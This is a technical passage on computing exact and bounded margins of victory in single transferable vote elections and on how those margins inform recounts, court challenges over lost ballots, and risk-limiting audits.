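Under IRV, one changed ballot can alter a tally by at most one vote if the same candidates are still standing. This made the IRV bounds simple, but an STV program can use it only if it checks which ballots might skip which candidates.

The transfer value causes a second difficulty. If some of C's ballots change, C's total changes, and so does the value of every ballot that C passes on. Let $v$ be C's unknown total after the changes and $\tau$ the transfer value. Then

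$$\tau v = v - 308.$$

Now let $y$ be the unknown number of ballots that read [C, E, D]. Let $q_E$ be 1 if E already has a quota and 0 otherwise, and define $q_D$ in the same way. When C takes a seat, these ballots give

$$\tau\, y\,(1-q_E) \text{ votes to E} \quad\text{and}\quad \tau\, y\, q_E\,(1-q_D) \text{ votes to D.}$$

The IRV program only added and subtracted its unknowns, so a fast solver for linear programs could solve it. These equations multiply unknowns together, which makes a program much harder to solve.

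### Searching forwards

Blom, Stuckey and Teague gave the first algorithm for computing exact STV margins, and lower bounds in larger contests, in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections* (2017). The journal version, *Toward Computing the Margin of Victory in Single Transferable Vote Elections*, appeared in 2019.

The algorithm searches a tree of partial election orders. Each step of an order either seats a candidate or eliminates one, so the search begins with two orders per candidate. The order in the actual count above begins *C in, E in, B out*. With $n$ candidates and $k$ seats, there are up to $n!\binom{n}{k}$ complete orders, which is 1,200 for this example and about $3.8\times10^{30}$ for 27 candidates and two seats.

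For each partial order, a program looks for the smallest number of changed ballots that would make the count begin in that order. Every step must obey the rules of the count. For example, a candidate can be eliminated only if nobody has a quota and nobody has a smaller tally.

Any complete order that begins with the same steps as a partial order must meet all of the partial order's conditions, plus more for the later rounds, so it needs at least as many changes. The value of a partial order is therefore a lower bound for every order that extends it. The search then uses branch and bound, as for IRV, and ignores orders that seat all the reported winners.

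Blom and colleagues first tried the exact version on 16 American IRV elections, recounted as if each had two seats. Given 12 hours per election, it found the exact margin in five and came within one vote in seven more. It ran out of time on three, all with at least eight candidates. Most real STV contests need a simpler program.

### Two simplifications

One simplification replaces each product of unknowns with linear limits on its value. Suppose a group can contain up to 1,000 ballots, with a transfer value from 0 to 1. If it has 500 ballots at a transfer value of 0.5, they are worth 250 votes. The coarsest linear limits allow any total between 0 and 500. Dividing the range of transfer values into five segments narrows the limits to 200 and 300, and using 25 segments narrows them to 240 and 260.

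A program with looser limits can reach an outcome with fewer changes than a real count would require. Finer segments reduce this error but take longer, as in Dublin West, where nine candidates contested three seats in the 2002 Irish general election and the best upper bound was 385 ballots.

| Segments | Lower bound on the margin | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 seconds |
| 15 | 153 | 4 minutes |
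| 25 | 211 | 8 minutes |
| 35 | 235 | 27 minutes |
| 60 | 257 | 65 minutes |
| 80 | 267 | 4 hours |
| 100 | 269 | 11 hours |

Using more segments can weaken the lower bound. In Glasgow's Craigton ward in 2007, the bound was 43 with 50 segments but only 31 with 80, because each program took longer to solve and the search had covered less of the tree when it reached its 24-hour limit.

The other simplification merges candidates who leave one after another. In the order *A out, C in, B out, E out, F out, D in*, the program can treat B and E as a single candidate who leaves in one round, so it has fewer rounds and ballot groups to represent. It no longer checks that B and E each had the smallest tally when they left. F stays separate. *Advances in STV Margin Computation* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2026) explains that merging the whole run would drop too many conditions and make the bound poor.

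Both simplifications can only lower the value of an order. So unlike in the IRV search, the value of a complete order is not an upper bound on the margin. An order with a value of 200 might require 260 changes. The search gives only a lower bound. A separate method has to supply an upper bound, and we know the exact margin only if the two bounds are equal.

The results on real contests in 2017 varied widely:

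| Contest | Seats | Candidates | Ballots | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlands, Glasgow, 2007 | 3 | 9 | 8,654 | 81 | 88 |
| Langside, Glasgow, 2007 | 3 | 8 | 9,334 | 224 | 246 |
| Drumchapel, Glasgow, 2007 | 4 | 10 | 8,680 | 335 | 1,325 |
| Meath, Ireland, 2002 | 5 | 15 | 64,081 | 275 | 1,135 |
| Northern Territory, Senate, 2016 | 2 | 19 | 102,027 | 3,121 | 23,373 |
| Australian Capital Territory, Senate, 2013 | 2 | 27 | 246,742 | 82 | 35,476 |

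An official would have learned from the bounds for Newlands almost exactly how many errors the result could withstand. The bounds for the Capital Territory were much further apart, with a lower bound of 0.03% of the ballots and an upper bound of 14%.

### Upper bounds from the reported count

Any set of ballot changes that alters the winners gives an upper bound on the margin. Two such sets are easy to find, and Blom and colleagues used the smaller.

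The first adapts Cary's upper bound for IRV. At each elimination in the actual count, it calculates how to eliminate a winner who has not yet been seated instead. In the five-candidate example, B is eliminated with 120 votes while A has 250. Moving 65 ballots from A to B ties them at 185, below D's 202. If A loses the tie-break, A's remaining ballots are exhausted, B is eliminated next, and D takes A's seat. The margin is therefore at most 65.

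The second method gives a losing candidate enough first preferences to reach a quota in the first round. B has 120 first preferences and needs 188 more to reach the quota of 308, while D has none and needs all 308. This bound matters mainly when every seat is filled before any candidate is eliminated, because the first method requires an elimination.

Both bounds can be far too high because each is based on only one way to change the result. When Blom and colleagues recounted the 2010 Oakland council race for district 6 as a two-seat election, the better bound was 2,527 ballots, while the true margin was 63.

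Searching for actual ballot changes gives a better bound. *Did That Lost Ballot Box Cost Me A Seat?* (Blom, Conway and colleagues, 2020) goes through the reported count and pairs winners with losers. For each pair, its greedy method takes the most valuable ballots in the winner's pile, rewrites them as ballots for the loser alone and reruns the whole count. It then tries fewer ballots if the set of winners changed, or more if it didn't. For A and B in the five-candidate election, it would start by rewriting 131 of A's ballots, one more than the gap between the two.

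A second version runs the official count until about ten candidates remain, then uses the lower-bound program to find a small change to that shortened contest. It applies all or part of this change to the full election and uses the greedy method to find how many more ballots must change. This version can move ballots between several pairs of candidates at once. It lowered the number of changes needed to elect a particular Liberal candidate in Tasmania in 2016 from 1,413 to 951.

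Neither version guarantees the smallest possible change. Each change they report is real, however, because a simulator confirms it under the full rules of the federal Senate, including the rounding. The software ConcreteSTV now implements a search of this kind. These are some of the smallest changes that Blom and colleagues found:

| Senate contest | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasmania | 71 | 13,915 |
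| South Australia | 1,772 | 27,362 |
| Victoria | 13,068 | 93,164 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 18,836 | 12,938 |

The three states each filled twelve seats in 2016 and six in 2019, which probably explains much of the difference between the two years. With more seats, the quota is lower and smaller parties compete for the last seat. In Tasmania in 2016, changing 71 of 339,159 ballots would have given One Nation a seat, and rounding lost 285 votes during that count.

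In the two-seat Capital Territory election of 2016, the upper bound on the margin fell from 44,499 votes to 18,836. Better searches can lower upper bounds further, but proving that no smaller change would alter the result requires a lower bound.

### Three ways to raise the lower bound

Solving a program for every partial order is slow, so the search first applies quick rules that compare the smallest and largest tallies each candidate could have. If these rules show that an order needs too many changes, the search discards it without solving its program. Blom, Ek and colleagues improved the rules in 2025 and also found a way to avoid searching equivalent orders. All three improvements are part of STV-26, which Blom and colleagues presented in 2026.

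**Ballot values.** If a ballot might have passed through an elected candidate's pile, the 2019 algorithm's quick rules gave it a value of 1 when computing a largest possible tally and 0 when computing a smallest. In the five-candidate example, 510 ballots could reach D from C. The quick rules therefore allowed D up to 510 votes, which is more than a quota, so they required no ballot changes for the order *C in, D in*. But C's ballots are worth only about 0.396 each after the transfer, so D can have at most 202 votes and needs at least 106 more for a quota. Each changed ballot can add at most one vote, so at least 106 ballots must change.

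Better minimum values for transferred ballots also improve the bound. Suppose a candidate is eliminated immediately after C is elected. E must then be below the quota of 308. If the transferred ballots are valued at 0, E has 350 votes, and 43 changes seem to be enough to bring E below the quota. But if E is below the quota, the 110 ballots that read [C, E, D] stop at E and add about 44 votes. E's total is then about 394, and bringing it below 308 takes 86 changes.

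**Displacement.** The old rules counted only the vote changes needed for the steps already in a partial order. The displacement bound also accounts for what must happen later. An order matters only if it changes the winners, so at least one reported winner must still lose. For a reported loser to replace a reported winner, the loser must at some point have at least as many votes as the winner while both are standing.

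For the order *C in, A in*, A needs 58 more votes for a quota, so the order had a value of 58 under the old rules. The reported winners are C, A and E, so once C and A are seated, the result changes only if E loses. E has at least 350 votes, while D, the strongest possible replacement, has at most 202. Changing one ballot narrows this gap by at most two votes, so replacing E requires changing at least 74 ballots.

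If several candidates are eliminated in a row, with no one winning a seat in between, their ballots keep their values, and after the last elimination every ballot is in the same pile whatever the order of elimination. The search can therefore keep one order and discard the others. In the 2013 Senate contest in the Capital Territory, for example, the first winner took a seat in round 1 and 19 candidates were eliminated in rounds 2 to 20, which could have happened in about $1.2\times10^{17}$ orders.

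With these rules, the five-candidate election is small enough to check by hand. C must take the first seat, because any other first step requires at least 80 changes. The table shows the orders that could follow, with *in* for a candidate who takes a seat and *out* for one who leaves:

| Order | Changes with the old values and no displacement | Changes with the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| *C in*, anyone *out* | 43 | 86 |
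| *C in, A in* | 58 | 74 |
| *C in, B in* | 188 | 188 |
| *C in, D in* | 0 | 106 |
| *C in, E in, A out* | 65 | 65 |
| *C in, E in, B out* | 0 | 84 |
| *C in, E in, D out* | 0 | 65 |
| *C in, E in, B in* | 188 | 188 |
| *C in, E in, D in* | 0 | 106 |

The remaining continuation, *C in, E in, A in*, is the reported result. In the sixth row, B's ballots go to A, who then leads D by 370 to 202. In the seventh row, B must pass D, which takes 41 changes, and then catch A, which takes 65. Those changes can overlap, so the bound is the larger number, 65.

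Every order of elections and eliminations that produces different winners requires altering at least 65 ballots, and moving 65 ballots from A to B is enough to achieve this. The lower and upper bounds are equal, so the margin is exactly 65.

### Springburn and the Capital Territory

Blom, Ek and colleagues tested their improved algorithm on 230 contests with a limit of three hours. In Glasgow's Springburn ward, the older algorithm had given a lower bound of 400 ballots. The new one raised it to 528, which equalled the upper bound, so the margin was exactly 528. In the 2022 Senate contest in the Australian Capital Territory, the best lower bound was 57 and the upper bound was 11,078.

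Other Scottish contests also have useful lower bounds. *Doing More With Less* (2025) lists a lower bound of 436 of 6,886 ballots for Aberdeen's Lower Deeside ward in 2022, where seven candidates sought three seats, and 161 of 8,869 for Glasgow's Greater Pollok ward, where eleven sought four. But it notes that the best known lower bound for some STV contests is 0, which gives no information about how close they were.

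Blom, Ek and colleagues recounted the Australian contests under a simpler transfer rule than the official one, so the bounds apply to the recounts and might not hold for the official counts.

A small election from Blom and colleagues shows how much the transfer rule can matter. Sixty voters fill two seats with a quota of 21:

| Ballots | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20 | P |
| 6 | P, R |
| 4 | Q, R |
| 6 | Q, R, S |
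| 9 | R, S |
| 15 | S, P, Q |

P takes the first seat with 26 votes. In the paper's version of the count, only ballots that name another available candidate share the surplus, so the six [P, R] ballots carry all five surplus votes to R. R then has 14 votes to Q's 10, Q is eliminated, and R takes the second seat. The margin is 2. Under the Scottish rule, all 26 ballots keep the same fraction of their value, and 20 of them exhaust. R receives about 1.15 votes and stays ahead of Q by 10.15 to 10. The winners are the same, but the margin falls to 1, because changing one [R, S] ballot to a ballot for Q now eliminates R and gives the seat to S.

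### Why the gap is so large in some contests

In the Capital Territory's two-seat contests, one candidate tends to win a seat in the first round, then many candidates with few votes are eliminated one by one before a second candidate reaches a quota. The search performs poorly on this pattern. In the four two-seat contests that Blom and colleagues studied, the two winners started with far more votes than anyone else, so the true margins were probably much larger than the lower bounds.

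A forward search considers the weak candidates first. Changing the order in which they are eliminated usually takes few ballots, so a partial order made up of such steps has a low value and the search cannot discard it. Keeping a strong candidate from a seat takes more ballots, but that step comes many rounds later. The IRV search works backward from the final round, so weak candidates added little computation in the 36-candidate race for mayor of Minneapolis.

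An experiment on the 2013 contest in the Capital Territory supports this explanation. In 24 hours, the full search solved 112,629 programs and reached a lower bound of only 82. Blom and colleagues then assumed that the candidates elected or eliminated in the first 20 rounds could not change. Under this assumption, the search finished in under two minutes, after solving 41 programs, with a value of 5,879. With finer segments, the value rose to 5,919.

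Those figures are not valid lower bounds for the whole election, since a smaller change might begin in one of the first 20 rounds, but they led to a tighter upper bound. When Blom and colleagues applied the suggested changes to the full election, the original winners still won, and the runner-up was 159 votes short when eliminated. Changing 80 more ballots closed that gap. The margin is therefore at most 5,999, down from the earlier upper bound of 35,476.

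The displacement bound and the discarding of equivalent orders address this weakness, but the 2022 result shows that they did not remove it. The search also merges the most candidates during long runs of eliminations, and every merger drops conditions that might have raised the bound.

### Higher bounds in 2026

STV-26 keeps the products of unknowns in the programs it solves, so it no longer approximates transfer values. It still merges eliminated candidates and still produces a lower bound. Blom and colleagues report exact or nearly exact margins for many real contests, including contests of the size common in Scottish councils and the United States. For large two-seat Australian contests, they report substantially higher lower bounds than before.

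In *STV Audit Graphs*, Heitzmann (2026) draws a graph of possible counts rather than finding the fewest ballot changes that would produce each order. The graph includes every way the count could go if an adversary could change a limited number of ballots in every round. Each point records who remains, who has won and in which round each winner took a seat, because the transfer values depend on that history. If every path leads to the same winners, changing that number of ballots cannot alter the result.

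The method returns the ballots to their original state after each round and lets the adversary change a completely different set in the next. There may be no single set of changes that produces the resulting path, so the bound can be lower than the true margin. Resetting the ballots makes it possible to check each step using only the tallies at one point in the graph.

Transfer values can be negative in this graph. It includes paths on which a candidate takes a seat with slightly less than a quota, since a few changed ballots could have supplied the rest. For example, a candidate seated with 300 votes when the quota is 308 would transfer ballots at a value of −8/300. If a ballot is transferred from two such candidates, its value becomes positive again, and one changed ballot might then affect later tallies by more than it should. Heitzmann's theorem therefore requires a wider gap between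 the paths inside the graph and those outside it.

Weak candidates create the same difficulty here as in the other search. For a three-seat contest in Portland, Oregon, with 16 candidates, the graph has 175 points, 111 of them in the first eight layers. In larger elections, the first half of the layers routinely contains more than 90% of the points. Heitzmann avoids most of these points by proving that a group of weak candidates must all leave before any of a chosen set of strong candidates leaves or reaches a quota. Deshpande and colleagues used a similar test to remove candidates who could not affect the result.

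The largest example is a Senate contest in Victoria with six seats, 65 candidates and 4,101,762 ballots. Four candidates are certain to take seats first. Heitzmann chose nine others as the strong set and could then remove 42 weak candidates together. Any subset of the remaining ten may still be standing at that point, so the graph has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible starting points. The resulting lower bound is 11,500 ballots, and the upper bound from ConcreteSTV is 16,021.

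That gap is far smaller than the one in the Capital Territory's 2022 contest, although Victoria had more seats and many more ballots. Heitzmann suggests combining the two approaches to narrow it further. The graph would identify the most plausible path to a different set of winners, and the program of Blom and colleagues would compute how many ballots that path actually requires. If that number were higher than the graph's figure, the procedure would move on to the next most plausible path.

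## What margins have been used for in real elections: recounts, lost ballots and audits

Many jurisdictions automatically recount an IRV election if the last two candidates finish close together. Blom, Stuckey and Teague report in *Election Manipulation 100* that the Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal elections, at the time recounted whenever fewer than 100 votes separated the two. The federal seat of Fairfax met that condition in 2013, with a last-round margin of four ballots.

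In Balmain in 2011, the last round made the Greens' win look much safer than it was. This doesn't affect whether a recount threshold of 100 votes is met, because the Greens narrowly survived an elimination by 775 votes, which is also above the threshold. The choice of margin can matter when the threshold is a percentage. In Pierce County's 2008 race for assessor, the last-round gap was 2.3% of the ballots, but the true margin corresponds to a gap of 0.7%. A rule that ordered recounts below 1% would have led to a recount only if it used the true margin.

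Officials could base the rule on the true margin, since the search described earlier takes a fraction of a second for most contests. But the search needs an electronic record of every ranking, and a hand count does not produce one.

Blom and colleagues also asked whether a recount rule based on the last round would stop someone who could alter those electronic records. For each of the 93 seats in the 2015 New South Wales election, they computed the fewest altered ballots that would change the winner and also leave the last two candidates at least 100 votes apart. In 91 seats, this number was about 50 ballots more than the margin. In Ballina and Lismore, avoiding a recount required no extra ballots, because the smallest set of changes that alters the winner can also leave a gap of at least 100 votes.

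The calculation makes the strong assumption that an intruder can see and rewrite every record. A recount rule based on the true margin would help against the smallest alterations. Blom and colleagues point out that it would not help against larger ones, because an intruder who changes enough records can make the false result look safe by either measure. Only comparing the records with the paper ballots would reveal that the result was false.

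### The margin of a parliamentary majority

The Liberal and National parties won 54 of the same 93 New South Wales seats, with 46% of first preferences to Labor's 34%. A majority takes 47 seats, so losing eight would have ended the government's majority. *Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* adds up the government's eight smallest margins, which run from 189 ballots in East Hills to 2,902 in Holsworthy. The total is 10,398 ballots, or 0.23% of the 4.56 million cast. Using the last-round margin for Lismore instead of the true one would have raised the total by 964.

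Giving Labor its own majority would have taken more changes, 22,746 across 13 seats, and giving Labor and the Greens a joint majority would have taken 16,349 across ten. For these figures, a candidate of the right party has to replace the winner, so the search starts only from elimination orders that end with such a candidate. In the seat of Sydney, 2,864 changes would have unseated the winner, but electing Labor would have taken 5,583.

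These totals apply only if every changed ballot falls in the seat where it does the most damage. It would take far more scanning errors, spread at random over 93 seats, to bring down the government, so the 0.23% figure is mainly relevant to deliberate interference.

### Western Australia's lost Senate ballots

In September 2013, 62 candidates stood for six Senate seats in Western Australia. According to the High Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Electoral Commission v Johnston* (2014), the last two seats depended on whether Murray Bow of the Shooters and Fishers or Jamie van Burgel of the Australian Christians went out at the 50th elimination. Neither was going to win a seat, but their ballots would go to different candidates. Zhenya Wang and Louise Pratt would take the last two seats if van Burgel went out first, and Wayne Dropulich and Scott Ludlam would take them if Bow did.

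Bow was ahead by 14 votes. Dropulich and Ludlam asked for a recount, and the state's electoral officer refused. On appeal, the national Electoral Commissioner ordered one, citing the importance of that elimination and the small gap. The recount covered about 96% of the votes, and during it staff discovered that 1,370 ballots were missing.

| Count | Bow | Van Burgel | Last two seats |
|---|---|---|---|
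| Before the recount | 23,515 | 23,501 | Wang, Pratt |
| Recount, without the lost ballots | 23,514 | 23,526 | Dropulich, Ludlam |
| Recount, plus earlier records of the lost ballots | 23,532 | 23,531 | Wang, Pratt |

Almost none of the lost ballots mattered at that elimination. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Media advisory* (2013) lists them by party, and 886 of the 1,370 were for the Liberals. Only 18 were for parties whose registered preferences went to Bow, and five were for parties whose preferences went to van Burgel. Those 23 ballots would give Bow a net gain of 13, just enough to overturn van Burgel's lead of 12.

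The officials declared Dropulich and Ludlam elected based on the recount, and three petitions challenged the result. Justice Hayne held that he could not use the earlier records, because losing the 1,370 ballots had prevented those electors from voting. Under Australian law, when an official's mistake prevents people from voting, a court deciding whether the mistake affected the result may not consider how they meant to vote. He could therefore only compare the 1,370 missing ballots with a gap of 12 or 14 votes, and he found it "inevitable" that the loss had likely affected the declared result. He declared the whole election void on 20 February 2014, according to the University of Melbourne's case page, *Australian Electoral Commission v Johnston*.

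The gap at a single elimination gives an upper bound on the number of extra ballots needed to change the winners. Here that bound was about a hundredth of the number of ballots lost, so the court did not need the exact margin. To uphold a result despite lost ballots, a court would need a lower bound, which is much harder to compute for an STV count of this size.

### The iVote failure in New South Wales

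In December 2021, New South Wales's online voting system, iVote, could not keep up with demand during the local council elections. Some registered voters did not receive their login details in time, and there was no record of how they would have voted.

The NSW Electoral Commission's *Assessment of potential impacts to the 2021 local government elections* (2021) examined the effect of the missing ballots in two stages. The commission first identified the contests where the gaps between candidates at key points in the count were small enough that the missing ballots could have changed the result. It then simulated the count in those contests, with random samples of ballots in place of the missing ones, and estimated how often the winners changed.

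The Tally Room's *The great NSW iVote crash* reports an estimated 43% chance of a different result in Singleton, where the final margin was three votes, and 7% in Shellharbour's Ward A, where it was four. The estimate was below 1% in Hay, Kiama and one ward of Parramatta. The NSW Electoral Commission asked the state's Supreme Court to void the elections in Singleton, Shellharbour Ward A and Kempsey. The court did so on 5 April 2022, according to the commission's *Report on the conduct of the Kempsey Shire Council election*.

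The estimates depend on the number of missing votes, which was uncertain. Information Age's *Three elections to be re-run after iVote debacle* gives 34 for Kempsey, 55 for Singleton and 54 for Shellharbour. ITPro's *Supreme Court rules NSW elections void after IT glitch* gives 134, 139 and 122, the numbers of people who registered for iVote but did not receive a voting number in time. Some of them may have voted another way or not at all. Vanessa Teague and Andrew Conway, researchers who published a rival analysis, found the commission's reasoning unconvincing. InnovationAus' *Tech glitch compromised NSW council elections* reports their conclusion that up to 39 of the 122 council results were open to question.

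Part of such a disagreement can come from the choice between a simulation and a margin. A simulation assumes that the missing voters resemble the people whose ballots were randomly sampled. A margin for added ballots assumes that the missing voters all vote in whatever way would most easily change the reported result. Fifty-five missing ballots can easily overturn a lead of three votes under either assumption. They could overturn a lead of 40 only if nearly all favoured the same candidate, so a simulation would put the chance close to zero, while the margin would leave the result in doubt. A court that wants certainty needs the margin, but a commission deciding whether to rerun a town's election may reasonably prefer the probability.

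### How the margin sets the size of an audit

A recount counts every ballot again, even when the result was never in doubt. A risk-limiting audit draws paper ballots at random and stops early if they give strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. Otherwise it continues to a full hand count, which corrects the result if it was wrong. The risk limit, commonly 5%, is the maximum chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

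The simplest version compares each paper ballot drawn with its electronic record. Suppose an election has $n$ ballots and a margin of victory of $M$. If the reported winner is wrong, at least $M$ of the records must be wrong, because fewer errors could not have changed the winner. The chance that $K$ random draws miss all of them is then at most

$$\left(1-\frac{M}{n}\right)^{K}.$$

For a 5% risk limit, the auditors need the smallest $K$ that brings this below 0.05, which is about $3n/M$. If the margin is 1% of the ballots, they need 299 draws without a mismatch, whether the election has 30,000 ballots or three million, and a margin of 0.1% requires almost 3,000.

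Pierce County's 312,771 ballots show what happens if the auditors use some other figure in place of the exact margin:

| Figure used | Ballots | Draws needed if all records match |
|---|---|---|
| Fast lower bound | 138 | 6,789 |
| Exact margin | 1,111 | 842 |
| Last-round margin | 3,650 | 256 |

The lower bound from Sarwate and colleagues is safe, but it requires nearly 6,000 more draws than the exact margin. The last-round margin is unsafe. If exactly 1,111 records were wrong, an audit that stopped after 256 draws would miss all of them 40% of the time, eight times the allowed risk.

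Some ballot records will be wrong even when the reported winner is right, and one such error should not force a full count. *Risk-limiting Audits for Nonplurality Elections* (Sarwate, Checkoway and Shacham, 2011) describes a test with a score that starts at 1. Each ballot that matches its record multiplies the score by slightly less than 1, and each error that had inflated the winner's lead multiplies it by more than 1. The audit can stop once the score falls below the risk limit, so a few errors lengthen the audit but need not lead to a full count.

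An audit can check paper ballots without being risk-limiting. California law requires a hand tally of 1% of precincts, and for its IRV elections San Francisco counted how many first, second and third choices each candidate received in the chosen precincts. The ballots [A, C] and [B, D] give the same totals as [A, D] and [B, C], but their votes transfer differently. A city task force constructed two complete elections with identical totals but different winners.

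### RAIRE and AWAIRE

An audit based only on the margin has to treat every misread ranking as a possible threat to the result, although most are harmless. For example, if a scanner swaps the second and third choices on a ballot that ranks A first in the 86-ballot election, the ballot still counts for A in every round because A is never eliminated.

RAIRE, an audit method for IRV, avoids computing the margin. It looks for a few simple comparisons between candidates which, if they are all true, rule out every other winner, and then tests each of them on the sample. For the 86 ballots, four comparisons are enough:

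1. A has more first preferences (40) than there are ballots ranking B above A (26).
2. A has more first preferences (40) than there are ballots ranking D above A (5).
3. With all four candidates standing, B has more votes than D (21 to 5).
4. With A, B and C standing, B has more votes than C (26 to 20).

The first comparison shows that A can't be eliminated while B remains, because A always has at least 40 votes and B at most 26. The second shows the same for A and D. So neither B nor D can win, and C can win only if B and D are both eliminated before A. The third comparison shows that B is not eliminated first, and the fourth shows that B is not eliminated second, after D. A could lose only in one of these two ways, so A wins.

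The auditors have to confirm only these four statements, not the reported elimination order. The closest comparison, B's lead of six over C, largely determines how many ballots they must sample. In this election, half that lead happens to equal the true margin of three. RAIRE searches possible elimination orders much as the margin algorithm does, but it looks for the set of comparisons that should need the smallest sample.

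*Doing More With Less* compares RAIRE with audits that only count mismatches, using simulations of 93 contests in New South Wales and 14 in the United States. When the errors could not affect the result, RAIRE could finish after a relatively small sample, while counting mismatches sometimes led to a full hand count. RAIRE generally needed fewer ballots even when every simulated error affected its weakest comparison. Auditors who have the electronic records can therefore usually check fewer ballots by using RAIRE instead of the exact IRV margin, though the margin is still useful for planning and disputes.

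RAIRE needs those records to choose its comparisons, while AWAIRE is designed for elections that have only paper ballots and a reported winner. For every elimination order that would elect someone else, AWAIRE continually tests several comparisons that would rule that order out. As the ballots come in, it gives more weight to the comparisons they support. The audit stops when the evidence has ruled out all those orders. There are 18 of them with four candidates and about 3.3 million with ten, so having many candidates makes AWAIRE harder to run, just as it makes margins hard to compute in theory.

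In 2019, San Francisco piloted an audit with RAIRE on its race for district attorney. A sample of 200 mail ballots was enough to confirm the winner of the mail vote at a 5% risk limit. Officials have much more experience auditing plurality contests. Blom and colleagues mention audits of four California elections in 2008 and of elections in more than 50 Colorado counties in 2017.

### Audits of multi-seat elections

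STV audits developed later because a ballot's value depends on the count. *A First Approach to Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and colleagues, 2021) gave the first method, for two-seat elections, but it was practical only if a candidate won a seat in the first round. *3+ Seat Risk-Limiting Audits for Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Blom, Ek and colleagues, 2025) extended it to more seats under the same condition.

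Their method can confirm the winners of the three-seat election with 1,230 ballots discussed earlier. C and E each reach the quota of 308 on first preferences, which is easy to test. A's seat is harder to confirm because D receives C's surplus, and the size of that surplus depends on C's exact total. In a three-seat contest, a transfer value cannot exceed 0.75. At that value, C's 510 ballots would give D 382 votes, more than A's 250 first preferences, so the auditors could not rule D out.

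They can do better by first testing an upper limit on the transfer value. If C has fewer than 560 votes, the transfer value is below 0.45, and D can have at most about 230 votes. A is then certain to stay ahead of both D and B, who has at most 120 votes. Reducing this upper limit would make it easier to confirm that A stays ahead of D, but harder to confirm the limit itself, since C's real total is 510. The program tries many limits in small steps and keeps the one that needs the smallest sample. In *RLAs for 2-Seat STV Elections*, Blom, Stuckey and colleagues (2024) added lower limits, which guarantee the winners a minimum number of transferred votes.

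Blom and colleagues tested the 2025 method on 513 Scottish council contests, all with a first-round winner. They simulated how many ballots each audit would need and counted it as feasible up to 2,500:

| Winners the audit could confirm | Three seats (252 contests) | Four seats (261 contests) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 32% |
| All but one | 29% | 30% |
| Fewer | 13% | 38% |

The full audits needed an average of 379 ballots with three seats and 635 with four. A partial audit is still useful because it limits any doubt to one or two named winners.

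An audit can also use a lower bound on the margin, which doesn't require a first-round winner. The lower bound for Glasgow's Greater Pollok ward is 161 out of 8,869 ballots, so 164 matching draws would meet a 5% risk limit. The Australian Capital Territory's 2013 Senate contest has a lower bound of 82 out of 246,742 ballots and would need 9,013 matching draws to meet the same limit. The weak bounds discussed in the previous section therefore directly increase the staff time an audit needs.

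Heitzmann avoids much of that cost by checking separately each step at which the count could leave the graph of plausible paths. A misread ballot then counts against the result only at the steps it could affect. He simulated audits of 26 contests with a 5% risk limit, after introducing errors into 2% of the records, roughly ten times the rate usually found in practice. These are some of the sample sizes that were enough in at least nine of ten trials:

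| Contest | Seats | Ballots cast | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Capital Territory, Senate, 2025 | 2 | 293,474 | 293 |
| Minneapolis parks board, 2025 | 3 | 113,348 | 453 |
| Tasmania, Senate, 2025 | 6 | 371,790 | 1,487 |
| Victoria, Senate, 2025 | 6 | 4,101,762 | 20,508 |
| Western Australia, Senate, 2025 | 6 | 1,622,016 | 108,134 |

Victoria's audit was among the first published for a six-seat Senate contest. The figures come from a test that uses a large-sample approximation and requires the auditors to fix the sample size in advance. A second test, which lets them stop at any time, succeeded in only eight of the 26 contests at this error rate. Heitzmann regards the first test as an early attempt that others will improve. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) applies graphs to Meek's version of STV, which recalculates the transfer values as the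 count proceeds.

Both tests failed in one contest, the Greystanes ward of Cumberland in New South Wales, where 21 votes out of nearly 20,000 decided the last round. No method can confirm so close a result from a small sample, and officials cannot know before the count whether the result will be that close. Judging by past elections, they can often compute a margin, or a bound on it, in time to act, but the next contest may be harder. Some electoral systems routinely produce close results. Cambridge, Massachusetts, fills nine council seats at once, and the margin for the ninth is regularly so small that Heitzmann left the city out of his tests and suggested auditing only the first eight.
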